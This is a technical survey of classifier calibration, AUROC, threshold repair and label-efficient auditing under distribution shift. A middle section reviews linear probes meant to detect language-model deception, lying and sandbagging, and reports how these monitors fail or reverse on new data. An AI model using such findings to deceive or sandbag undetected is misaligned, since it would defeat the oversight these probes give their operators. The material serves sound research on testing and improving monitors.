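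Pretrained models can still be badly overconfident when the shift is severe. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models, most of them pretrained, on classifying satellite and aerial pictures. They trained only a simple final layer on top of each model, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or blur to the test pictures. The heaviest clouds cut average accuracy from 84% to 15%. On clear pictures, the pretrained models had an average ECE under 0.04. Under the heaviest clouds, ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across all 16 models, and almost all of them were overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted to clear pictures did not help. Under moderate cloud, the average ECE of the models pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery went from 0.400 to 0.403.

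Choosing the model with the best calibration on clear pictures wouldn't have helped either, because the models' calibration rankings with and without moderate cloud were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). Lehmann and colleagues suspect that models pretrained on satellite imagery respond too little to damage in the picture. These models' features changed less under distortion than those of models pretrained on ordinary photographs, so little in the final layer's input would have lowered its confidence. The evidence is correlational, and one model whose features changed just as little was the least overconfident of all.

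The results for natural and artificial shifts are compatible. With large pretrained models, moderate shifts harm calibration less than they used to, but a model that has lost most of its accuracy can still assign high confidence to its predictions.

Language models have similar trouble. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a version of Mistral-7B trained on human preferences was miscalibrated on unfamiliar data mainly because it was overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guard models, gave less reliable confidence estimates than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. Using a separate model to check the guard doesn't solve the problem. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate the probability that a guard's decision was correct, and on 13 datasets held out from training, the best-calibrated combination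 still had an ECE of 0.206.

### A toxicity classifier that fails confidently

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied a classifier that separates toxic comments from harmless ones. A language model turns each comment into an embedding of 896 or 1,024 numbers, and the classifier computes a weighted sum of them. A developer may update the language model, which changes the embeddings, without changing the classifier. The researchers simulated such updates by adding random noise to the embeddings and rescaling them to length 1.

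With the noise, accuracy fell to 51.7% on a test set that was half toxic, while mean confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. The classifier made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. When its confidence was 90%, it was right 56% of the time. Sending every prediction below 80% confidence to a human reviewer would have caught only about 28% of the errors.

Comparing accuracy with mean confidence reveals this failure, because the two differ by 21 points, far more than chance could produce with 2,000 test comments. The minimum derived above doesn't reveal it, because the accuracy of 51.7% is just over the 50% share of the most common label.

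The confidence persists because of how the classifier converts its weighted sum s into a probability:

probability of toxic = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 3 gives a 95% probability that the comment is toxic, and a sum of −3 gives the same probability that it is harmless. Noise that moves the sum from 3 to −3 reverses the predicted label but leaves the confidence at 95%. Random noise reverses many labels without systematically moving the sums towards zero, where confidence would be low.

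The paper's description of the noise is misleading, however. It equates a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree in the direction of the embedding. But 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and with 896 coordinates the total length of the noise is about:

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

The embedding has length 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to it, so the noise turns it by about arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. A one-degree turn would be correct for another kind of drift in the study, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. That drift should do little harm to the ranking of comments because, apart from rescaling, it changes every weighted sum by the same amount. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report near-random ranking for it at the highest drift levels.

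The experiment shows that a large random disturbance can ruin a classifier's accuracy without much reducing its confidence, but not that a one-degree change would. The researchers caution that real updates may alter embeddings differently. They also report that 38.4% of all test comments received confident wrong labels, which looks wrong because 72% of a 48.3% error rate is about 35%.

### Why confidence hides the direction of the errors

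Confidence is the probability a classifier assigns to the label it chooses, so 73% confidence in "toxic" counts the same as 73% confidence in "harmless". Three hypothetical classifiers show what this hides on a test set that is half toxic.

| Labels given | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Mean probability of "toxic" | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "harmless" | 73% | 50% | 27% | All misses |
| All "toxic" | 73% | 50% | 73% | All false alarms |
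| Half each, at random | 73% | 50% | 50% | Half misses, half false alarms |

All three are overconfident by 23 points and have an ECE of 0.23. The mean probability of "toxic" distinguishes them because it depends on which label the confidence is in. If it is well below the true share of toxic comments, missed toxic comments are the more likely problem. This check is much like counting predicted labels, and it also requires an estimate of the true share.

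ECE can mislead someone who cares about one kind of error. Among the language models that Hu ranked as content moderators, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed the largest share of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE, 0.368, because it confidently flagged harmless items. When Hu calculated ECE separately for each true class, Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, and OLMo had the reverse pattern.

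These separate figures help identify the direction of the errors, but they don't measure calibration for each class in the sense defined earlier. Suppose 70% of items are harmless and a classifier gives every item a 70% probability of being harmless. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is 30 points below its accuracy on harmless items, which it always gets right, and 70 points above its accuracy on harmful items, which it always gets wrong. The 70-point gap comes from labelling every item harmless, not from miscalibration.

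### Low confidence as a warning sign

Even if confidence is wrong on average, it could still be useful if wrong predictions had lower confidence than right ones, because an operator could then send the least confident cases to a person. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by discarding the least confident 10% of predictions. On clear pictures, this raised accuracy on the rest. As the distortion grew, the gain shrank towards zero, and for a few overconfident models, discarding predictions slightly lowered accuracy on the rest.

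Better calibration doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find. Zhu and colleagues found that many popular calibration methods made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones by their confidence, even on familiar kinds of data. Such methods often match average confidence to accuracy by lowering confidence for right and wrong predictions alike, which can narrow the gap in confidence between them.

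Many systems also use low confidence to detect inputs unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this confuses two kinds of uncertainty. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can have low confidence on a blurry picture of one of them, even though the picture is of a familiar kind. It may also label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence if the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats. Its probabilities indicate which known label fits best, and its training did not require it to recognise when none of them fits.

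The researchers found both errors in their experiments. Models made uncertain predictions on ordinary ImageNet photographs that contained several objects, although these came from the same source as the training data. The opposite error appeared when the researchers set detection thresholds so that 95% of familiar images would pass as familiar. On average across 14 models and several measures of uncertainty, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too. The result was worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets passing as familiar.

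This is compatible with the finding that outputs drift towards a cautious constant as inputs become less familiar, because that finding describes averages over many inputs. The average can move towards the constant while plenty of individual inputs keep high confidence, and a detector has to judge inputs one at a time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple confidence scores remain competitive with more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks, but they argue that the whole family of methods has errors that better scoring can't remove.

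They also examined the usual remedies. Ensembles and related methods measure uncertainty about which model is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, even if unfamiliar inputs still exist. Larger models learn more features that can distinguish new inputs from old ones, but only slowly. Training a model to be unsure about a collection of unusual images improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images whose correct labels were still among the known classes. The last result points to a conflict between detecting new classes and classifying shifted images correctly. A classifier meant to work on images from a new hospital should ignore the differences between hospitals, so we shouldn't expect its confidence to drop when the hospital changes.

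Another option is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the porcupines.

When a batch of shifted inputs is already available, a more direct method is to train a separate classifier to tell them from the training inputs, as Kang and colleagues did to measure the size of their shifts. This needs no true labels and doesn't depend on the original classifier's confidence. It can show that the new inputs differ, but not whether the difference causes errors.

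## Telling a misplaced threshold from a lost or reversed ranking

A classifier that misses dangerous cases on shifted data may still give them higher scores than the safe ones. If every score has dropped, the dangerous cases can end up just below a threshold they used to exceed, and lowering the threshold fixes the problem. If the scores no longer separate the two classes, no threshold will work. If the dangerous cases now score lower than the safe ones, lowering the threshold blocks mostly safe cases before it catches many dangerous ones. Recall can be the same in all three situations, so you need a labelled sample with scores to tell them apart.

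### What AUROC measures

To calculate AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, compare every positive case with every negative case and count the pairs in which the positive case scores higher. A tie counts as half:

AUROC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (positive cases × negative cases)

Suppose three unsafe requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The first unsafe request outscores all three safe ones, and the other two each outscore two. The unsafe request therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78.

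AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores halve, AUROC is still 0.78, but a threshold of 0.5, which used to flag three requests, now flags none. For the same reason, temperature scaling doesn't change AUROC when there are two classes. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, so under pure label shift it changes only by chance.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, and the area under it equals the share of pairs won. A classifier that gives every case the same score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

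### Different failures with the same recall

Suppose a classifier's scores follow a bell curve in each class, with a standard deviation of 1. Safe cases centre on 0, unsafe cases centre on 2, and the threshold is 1. The threshold is one standard deviation from each centre, so the classifier gets 84% of each class right. For bell curves like these, AUROC depends only on the distance between the centres:

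AUROC = Φ(distance / √2) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table compares this classifier with three hypothetical versions that fail in different ways, all with the threshold still at 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe cases that pass.

| Situation | Safe centre | Unsafe centre | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
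|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0 | 2 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Every score falls by 2 | −2 | 0 | 16% | 0.1% | 58% | 0.92 |
| No signal | 0 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reversed ranking | 2 | 0 | 16% | 84% | 16% | 0.08 |

When every score falls by 2, balanced accuracy drops to 58%, which looks close to guessing, but AUROC doesn't change. Moving the threshold to −1 restores 84% accuracy on both classes. If the scores carry no signal, every threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the classifier needs different features or new training. If the ranking is reversed, flagging cases below the threshold instead of above it restores 84%.

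Ordinary accuracy can hide the fall in scores. If only 1% of cases are unsafe, accuracy rises from 84% to 99% even as recall drops from 84% to 16%, because almost all the false alarms disappear. If every score rose by 2 instead, recall would be nearly perfect, but the classifier would block 84% of safe cases.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at a strict threshold. If an operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of safe cases, the threshold on familiar data must rise to 2.33, where recall is 37%.

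### Running the test

The test needs true labels and raw scores for a random sample of the shifted data.

1. **Plot the scores separately for each true class**, with the current threshold marked. Two separate humps on the same side of the line mean that the threshold is in the wrong place.
2. **Compute AUROC with an interval.**
3. **Find the best threshold.** A common choice is the one with the highest Youden's J (recall minus the false alarm rate). If a miss costs more than a false alarm, choose the threshold with the lowest total cost instead.
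4. **Check that threshold on labelled cases that played no part in choosing it.**

The usual 95% interval for AUROC comes from the bootstrap, which *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) explains step by step. Each repetition samples the scored cases at random with replacement, keeping the number from each group fixed, and computes AUROC on the sample. After 1,000 repetitions, the interval is the range that remains once the 25 lowest and 25 highest results are discarded.

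Related cases, like the recordings from the same person in the earlier example, have to stay together in these draws. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested each medical fact with a right and a wrong answer, so they resampled whole facts. The bootstrap also fails on tiny samples. The classifier ranked one of their subsets, which had only eight items, perfectly, so every resample was perfect too. This gave an interval from 1.0 to 1.0, which they rightly call unreliable.

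The fourth step matters because the best threshold on a small sample partly fits noise. If a classifier has no signal, the best threshold for 20 safe and 20 unsafe cases still averages about 59% balanced accuracy on those same cases. With 200 of each, the average is 53%.

If the sample mixes several sources, AUROC can fall even when the ranking within each source is intact, so it should also be measured within each source. Suppose that in the worked example the scores drop by 2 in half the data and stay the same in the other half. AUROC is 0.92 within each half but only about 0.84 overall, because unsafe cases from the lowered half score no higher on average than safe cases from the other. A separate threshold for each half would fix the problem.

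### A threshold that moves with the writing style

In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, one shift mostly moved the threshold and another damaged the ranking. They studied linear probes that estimated whether an answer to a medical question was correct. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) by a learned weight and adds up the results.

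The researchers took 500 questions from a medical exam and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Average AUROC was 0.775 on new textbook questions and about 0.10 lower in the other styles, so the probes kept much of their ability to rank. But for one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. An operator who kept it at 0.5 for every style would have got much worse results than the AUROC suggests.

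Some of that range may be noise, because each style had only 200 test items and several thresholds can be almost equally good. The researchers also picked the best layer of the model separately for each style, so the thresholds may not all belong to the same probe.

On questions from a different medical exam, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60, too close to chance for any threshold to work well. Rewriting the new questions in the style of the first exam, with the answers unchanged, left the average at 0.56. When the language model that had written the training data rewrote the answers too, AUROC rose to 0.73. The probes therefore seem to rely partly on how the answers were written.

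### Deception probes on unfamiliar datasets

Researchers also train probes to detect when a language model is being deceptive. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), an early example, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B.

In 2026, one researcher tested how well such probes transfer between three of that project's datasets. The first contains roleplayed conversations in which a character is honest or deceptive, the second comes from an insider-trading scenario, and the third concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researcher fed the 70B model's responses to five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and averaged each model's activations over the response. For each model, the researcher trained one probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two.

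On new examples from the training dataset, mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on other datasets, it was 0.468, and 11 tests were below 0.5. The probes trained on roleplaying did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273, which means they ranked deceptive answers below honest ones in roughly four pairs out of five. Bootstrap standard errors were at most 0.016, so chance can't explain the reversal. Multiplying these probes' scores by −1 would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but only someone with labelled sandbagging examples would know to do it.

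The small models read the responses but didn't write them, so their activations may lack what a deceptive model's activations would contain. The answer format also changed from free dialogue to multiple choice. Probes trained on sandbagging reached at least 0.99 on that dataset even in the smallest model, which suggests that its two classes differ in something easier to detect than deception. The test didn't include the 70B model, so it doesn't contradict the original result.

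The same researcher used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to test whether the format caused the reversal. Replacing each sandbagging response with a standard sentence that stated only the chosen answer raised AUROC from 0.22 to 0.43. But when the probe used only the last four tokens (words or parts of words) of each response, the same replacement lowered AUROC from 0.58 to 0.39. So the reversal depends on which activations the probe averages, and format alone doesn't explain it.

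Another experiment with these two datasets found no reversal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on roleplaying with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five small models. Its AUROC on sandbagging was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the other test. On two insider-trading datasets, it scored 0.706 and 0.874. The probe read activations about halfway through the model, at a layer that earlier work had found best for transfer, while the other test read them just over a quarter of the way through. Knowing which datasets and model were used is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the sandbagging ranking.

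Other work on deception probes also finds that transfer is unreliable, though complete reversals are less common. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) tested probes for eight behaviours, and deception had the largest drop in AUROC when the subject matter changed. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data for Gemma 3 models, but these collapsed when the writing style changed. *Rift* (2026) reports a more encouraging mean of 0.873 for probes moved between prompt formats within one model family, though prompt structure explains part of that transfer.

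### How a classifier can do worse than guessing

A probe that finds nothing useful should score about 50%. The earlier arithmetic shows when a result is truly below chance, but not why. Researchers who train truth probes discussed this question online after some probes scored below 50% on held-out statements from the same collection as the training data. If the training and held-out sets are large, independent samples, a probe that learns only noise should predict the more common label and get at least half the cases right.

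Accuracy fell far below 50% because the training and test sets weren't independent. The dataset had about 1,500 statements about where cities are and 1,500 negated ones, and a random 80% went into training. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If all five true ones and three false ones land in the training set, the probe may learn to associate "India" with truth. It would then get the two test statements wrong, since both are false. The same effect can produce an accuracy of zero when a test holds out one example at a time. When one of the researchers repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples of a different kind, accuracy no longer fell far below 50%.

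A score like this comes from a faulty test, so flipping the probe's labels would be a mistake. The fix is to keep related statements on the same side of the split or to collect new test data.

A ranking can also reverse because the probe learned something that was true of the training data but is false of the new data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a text-only classifier that was trained on statements pairing a city with a country and memorised some of the pairs. The new dataset contained the same pairs with "not" inserted, which makes every true statement false and every false one true, and accuracy was 35%. Fresh data of the same kind wouldn't raise that figure, because the reversal comes from the data themselves.

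*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reversed the relationship between truthfulness and following instructions. A model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Seven of eight earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.032 to 0.393, apparently because they had learned to associate honesty with following instructions.

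The geometry of linear probes puts lost and reversed rankings on one scale. A probe's score depends on a single direction in the space of activations. Suppose that on the new data the two classes lie two standard deviations apart along some other direction, at an angle θ to the probe's, and that activations vary equally in all directions. The distance between the classes in the probe's scores is then 2 cos θ, and:

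AUROC = Φ(2 cos θ / √2)

That gives an AUROC of 0.92 at 0°, 0.76 at 60°, 0.50 at 90° and 0.24 at 120°. A moderate turn therefore lowers AUROC only a little, while a turn of more than 90° reverses the ranking. Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35° when developers trained new models from a base model. Applying the base model's probe unchanged to the new models still changed AUROC by at most 0.027 on prompts of the kind used in training.

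Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so ordinary angles can mislead. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, corrected for this with a weighted cosine between the weights of two probes, w_A and w_B:

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / (√(w_A·Σw_A) × √(w_B·Σw_B))

Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, so the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Across pairs of datasets, this similarity predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Calculating it requires a second probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, so it can explain a reversal but can't predict one without labels.

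Ying and colleagues also trained probes on prompts that told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement broke the user's expectation in that setting, so the researchers labelled it a lie. Ordinary true statements are honest, and on ordinary statements these probes ranked most pairs of honest and dishonest statements the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.28. The meaning of the label had changed, as in the textbook example where every "cat" label becomes "dog".

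### Averages near 0.5

AUROC here is the chance that a probe ranks a true answer as more truthful than a false one. A mean AUROC of 0.5 over several datasets could come from a probe that is useless on all of them, or from one that ranks answers very well on some and backwards on others. Two of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested on Llama-3.3-70B are of the second kind. Earlier researchers built each of these from a single question by comparing the model's activations for "yes" and "no".

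| Test | "Are you a helpful AI?" | "Are you being deceptive?" |
|---|---|---|
| True answers as an assistant, false ones in character | 0.549 | 0.196 |
| Both answers under the same character prompt | 0.325 | 0.655 |
| Context makes the false answer more likely | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Character privately believes the false answer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| False answer follows the formatting rule | 0.046 | 0.956 |
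| **Mean** | **0.542** | **0.490** |

Each probe ranks one test perfectly, either in the correct order or in reverse, but someone who saw only the means would discard both as noise. The mean absolute distance from 0.5, about 0.3 for both, would have revealed this. Chance also inflates that distance on small samples, so it's safer to publish every AUROC with its interval.

The mean of 0.468 in the transfer test of five small models is partly a mixture of this sort. Without the five tests from roleplaying to sandbagging, the mean rises to about 0.52, which is little better than chance. Six of the remaining 25 tests were also below 0.5.

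The same thing can happen within one dataset. If the filter that worked only in English scored dangerous English requests 0.9 and safe ones 0.1, and did the reverse in other languages, its AUROC over all requests would be exactly 0.5.

Average accuracy can also overstate how well a deployed classifier would do. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) describes about 1,500 truth probes for Llama-2-13B, each tested on 18 datasets ranging from city locations to film reviews. Among the probes from the middle and later layers, 36% kept more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the new dataset. For most datasets, though, the evaluation only checked whether a correct answer scored higher than the wrong answers to the same question. For two others, it used the best threshold for that dataset. Both methods measure the ranking, so the results don't show how well a single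 fixed threshold would have done.

The 80% criterion is also easier to meet on datasets where the best probe is less accurate. With two equally common answers, a coin flip scores 50%, which is 51% of the best probe's accuracy if that probe scores 99%, but 83% if it scores 60%.

### Choosing a repair

If only the threshold is wrong, an operator can sometimes repair it using scores for safe cases alone, by choosing a threshold that limits false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger it. This requires a reasonable number of safe cases. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) omits recall at a 1% false alarm rate for any dataset with fewer than 100 negatives, where a single false alarm exceeds the limit. The method controls false alarms only on data like those used to set the threshold,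 and it does not measure how many dangerous cases the classifier catches.

When the ranking is lost, training new probes on labelled target data can show whether the activations still contain the signal. Yoo and Skapars did this for each target dataset, and AUROC rose to between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore still contained the signal, but the roleplaying probe used the wrong direction to detect it. They then had a language model describe 100 directions in the roleplaying activations and pick those that seemed likely to apply elsewhere. Retraining on these directions alone raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading datasets without using its labels, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

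More training data helps if it is more varied. Kumar trained probes on text in several styles, and they reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. Ying and colleagues found that one probe trained on all their domains together did well on each, including those where transfer from a single domain had failed. Adding more of the same data can do harm. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes that detect lies from a model's activations got steadily better on familiar lies as the training set grew, but beyond about 560 examples they got worse on new types of lie.

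Training on varied examples also has limits. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned language models to detect their own lies, using half the lie types from 12 settings. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest.

Reversing the scores is the repair that takes the least work and is the easiest to get wrong. A few labeled cases are enough to confirm a strong reversal. With ten cases of each class, an AUROC of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.1, which puts it about three standard errors below 0.5. Distinguishing an AUROC of 0.45 from 0.5 takes around 270 cases of each class.

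The result holds only for the data in the sample. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that probes trained on different sources to estimate whether a model's answer is right sometimes rank the same target in roughly opposite orders. The developers of the "Are you being deceptive?" probe had already reversed its scores once because that worked better in their own experiments. Reversing them again would raise its AUROC from 0.196 to 0.804 on the first test in the table and from 0 to 1 on the fourth, but lower it from 0.956 to 0.044 on the last. If an operator can't tell which of these situations a new input belongs to, neither the current scores nor the reversed ones are reliable, and the probe needs retraining.

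## Labelling a sample and finding patterns among the errors

Twenty labelled cases can confirm that a classifier's ranking is strongly reversed. Estimating how many dangerous cases it misses usually takes far more, because misses are rare among the cases it did not flag. How much people learn from a given number of labels depends on which cases they label. They can also use the labels to check whether the errors share a feature, such as a language or a turn of phrase, that would help predict future errors.

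### Sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately

Suppose a filter flags 200 of 10,000 requests. A random sample of 400 would contain only about eight flagged requests, too few to estimate the share of false alarms. Labelling only flagged requests solves that problem but leaves the misses unmeasured. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that labels from flagged items alone can't put any useful upper limit on the number of missed positives, however many labels there are, so some labels have to come from unflagged requests.

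It is therefore better to sample the two groups separately. Say people label 300 of the 9,800 unflagged requests and find no dangerous ones. The filter may still miss quite a few. If A of M unflagged cases are positive, the chance that a random sample of m contains none of them is at most the following, a bound that *SemReuse* (2026) uses to certify recall:

(1 − A/M)^m

If 98 of the 9,800 requests were dangerous, or 1%, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be about 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the sample only just rules out 98 misses, and somewhat smaller numbers remain plausible. In general, after n negative results in a row, the upper limit on the proportion of misses is about 3/n. An exact calculation for sampling without replacement lowers the limit slightly, to 95 misses.

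If 150 of the flagged requests are truly dangerous, 98 misses would mean a recall of 60%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that where 1% of items are relevant, proving that missed ones make up at most 0.5% of all items guarantees a recall of only 50%. To guarantee 90% recall in the example of dangerous requests, people would have to rule out 17 or more misses, which means labelling about 1,700 unflagged requests and finding none dangerous. For any procedure, the number of labels needed grows roughly as the number of unflagged cases divided by the number of misses to rule out, even if the auditor may label every flagged case and choose each new case based on earlier results.

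When the sample does contain misses, the results need reweighting. Suppose people label 100 flagged requests, half of all those flagged, and find that 75 are dangerous. They also label 300 unflagged requests, 3% of all those unflagged, and find that two are dangerous. Each flagged request in the sample represents two, and each unflagged one represents about 33, so the filter caught an estimated 150 dangerous requests and missed 65. Its recall is therefore about 70%. Without reweighting, it would be calculated as 75 out of 77, or 97%.

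| Outcome | In the sample | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 75 of 100 flagged | 150 | 131 to 165 |
| False alarms | 25 of 100 flagged | 50 | 35 to 69 |
| Misses | 2 of 300 unflagged | 65 | 18 to 235 |
| Correct passes | 298 of 300 unflagged | 9,735 | 9,565 to 9,782 |

These are Wilson intervals, multiplied by the size of each group. Combining their endpoints gives a recall between 36% and 90%, with about 90% confidence because either interval could be wrong. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the number of misses, so any further labels should go to unflagged requests.

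The margin of error on a recall estimate depends on how many actual positives people find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that about 100 positives are enough to estimate a recall of around 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If 2% of requests are dangerous, finding 100 dangerous requests by simple random sampling requires labelling about 5,000 requests.

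### Spending labels where errors are likely

Confidence scores can reduce the labelling needed to find errors. One way is to divide the cases into groups by confidence, sample at random within each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its share of all cases. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the resulting estimate is valid even when confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence is only used to sort the cases into groups. The grouping helps if error rates differ between groups, regardless of the confidence the classifier reported.

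Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also vary the chance of selection within each group, so that suspicious cases enter the sample more often. They then correct for the uneven selection:

error rate = Σ (group's share of cases) × (average of z × p/q in that group's sample)

Here z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, q is the chance of drawing the case, and p is what that chance would be if every case in the group were equally likely to be drawn. If q is four times p, the case therefore counts as a quarter of a case.

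This method can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when errors are rare. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as 900 random ones. For a breast cancer classifier and 50 labels, uneven selection alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but combining it with groups matched the precision of 1.65 times as many random labels. On another set of digits, uneven selection alone matched 3.4 times as many random labels, and adding groups reduced this to 2.2 times.

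The correction works only if every case has some chance of being selected. The earlier toxicity classifier made most of its errors with high confidence, so someone who labelled only its low-confidence predictions would have missed most of its errors and had no way to estimate its error rate.

Many teams now have a language model do the labelling, which creates a problem among unflagged cases. Suppose ten of the 9,800 unflagged requests are dangerous, and the labelling model wrongly marks 1% of harmless requests as dangerous. It would report about 98 misses that don't exist along with the ten that do. If it also overlooked half of the real ones, the total would only fall from about 108 to 103. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that when violations are rare, the labeller's false positive rate dominates the error, and that estimating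 so small a rate takes many human-checked negatives. In the example, having people check every reported miss would remove the 98 false ones but wouldn't recover any real ones the model overlooked.

### Searching for subgroups with concentrated errors

The simplest way to find patterns among the errors is to split the labelled cases by properties already recorded, such as language, source, length or date, and compare the miss and false alarm rates in each group. This would expose the filter that works only in English, but it won't find a subgroup defined by a property that nobody recorded.

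Programs can search for such subgroups, which researchers call error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a slice as a subgroup whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret. The search needs labelled data from outside the training set, because a network often fits its training examples almost perfectly, leaving few errors to study.

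Many methods group cases by the network's internal features, then have a separate language model describe each group. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that the description may have little to do with why the classifier failed. Their method, *CB-SLICE*, works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts alone. For each kind of error, the method changes one predicted concept at a time and measures how much the diagnosis shifts. It groups the errors by the most influential concepts and describes each group by the concepts that most affect membership in it.

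This ties the explanation to the classifier's own calculation, but only for networks built this way. The method groups only the errors, so an analyst still has to compare them with correct predictions. If 60% of errors involve dark skin and so do 60% of all cases, the classifier is no more likely to make an error on dark skin than on other skin.

*GH-ESD* (2025), which deals with tasks such as detecting objects in images, starts from hypotheses about what causes errors and scores how strongly each case fits them. It counts a hypothesis as a systematic failure only if errors become steadily more common as the fit gets stronger. This pattern is less likely to arise by chance than a high error rate in one group with an arbitrary boundary. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which was tested on toxicity classification, instead has a person judge whether particular errors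 belong to a suspected subgroup and uses each answer to refine the search.

Researchers usually test these methods on data with a known bias and check whether the methods recover it, as Konforti and colleagues did. Success shows that a method can find a strong pattern, but gives much less information about how often it reports patterns that don't exist, which matters more to someone examining a new classifier.

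### How a wide search invents patterns

If an analyst tests 34 properties that have nothing to do with the errors, each at the usual 5% significance level, 1.7 of them will look significant on average. Combinations of properties multiply the opportunities. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a way to check such findings, called JANUS:

1. List the yes/no properties to test before looking at the errors, and split the labelled cases into two parts.
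2. In one part, calculate the gap between the error rates of cases with and without each property.
3. Shuffle the yes/no values among the cases many times to see how large a gap chance can produce, and keep only the properties whose gaps stand out.
4. In the other part, confirm a property only if the gap has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

In one test of JANUS, a language model had to look up codes in linked tables and got 102 of 160 questions right. Its error rate was 65% when a question required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% when it did not. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, but four of those five were combinations that included the long chain, so they were not separate causes.

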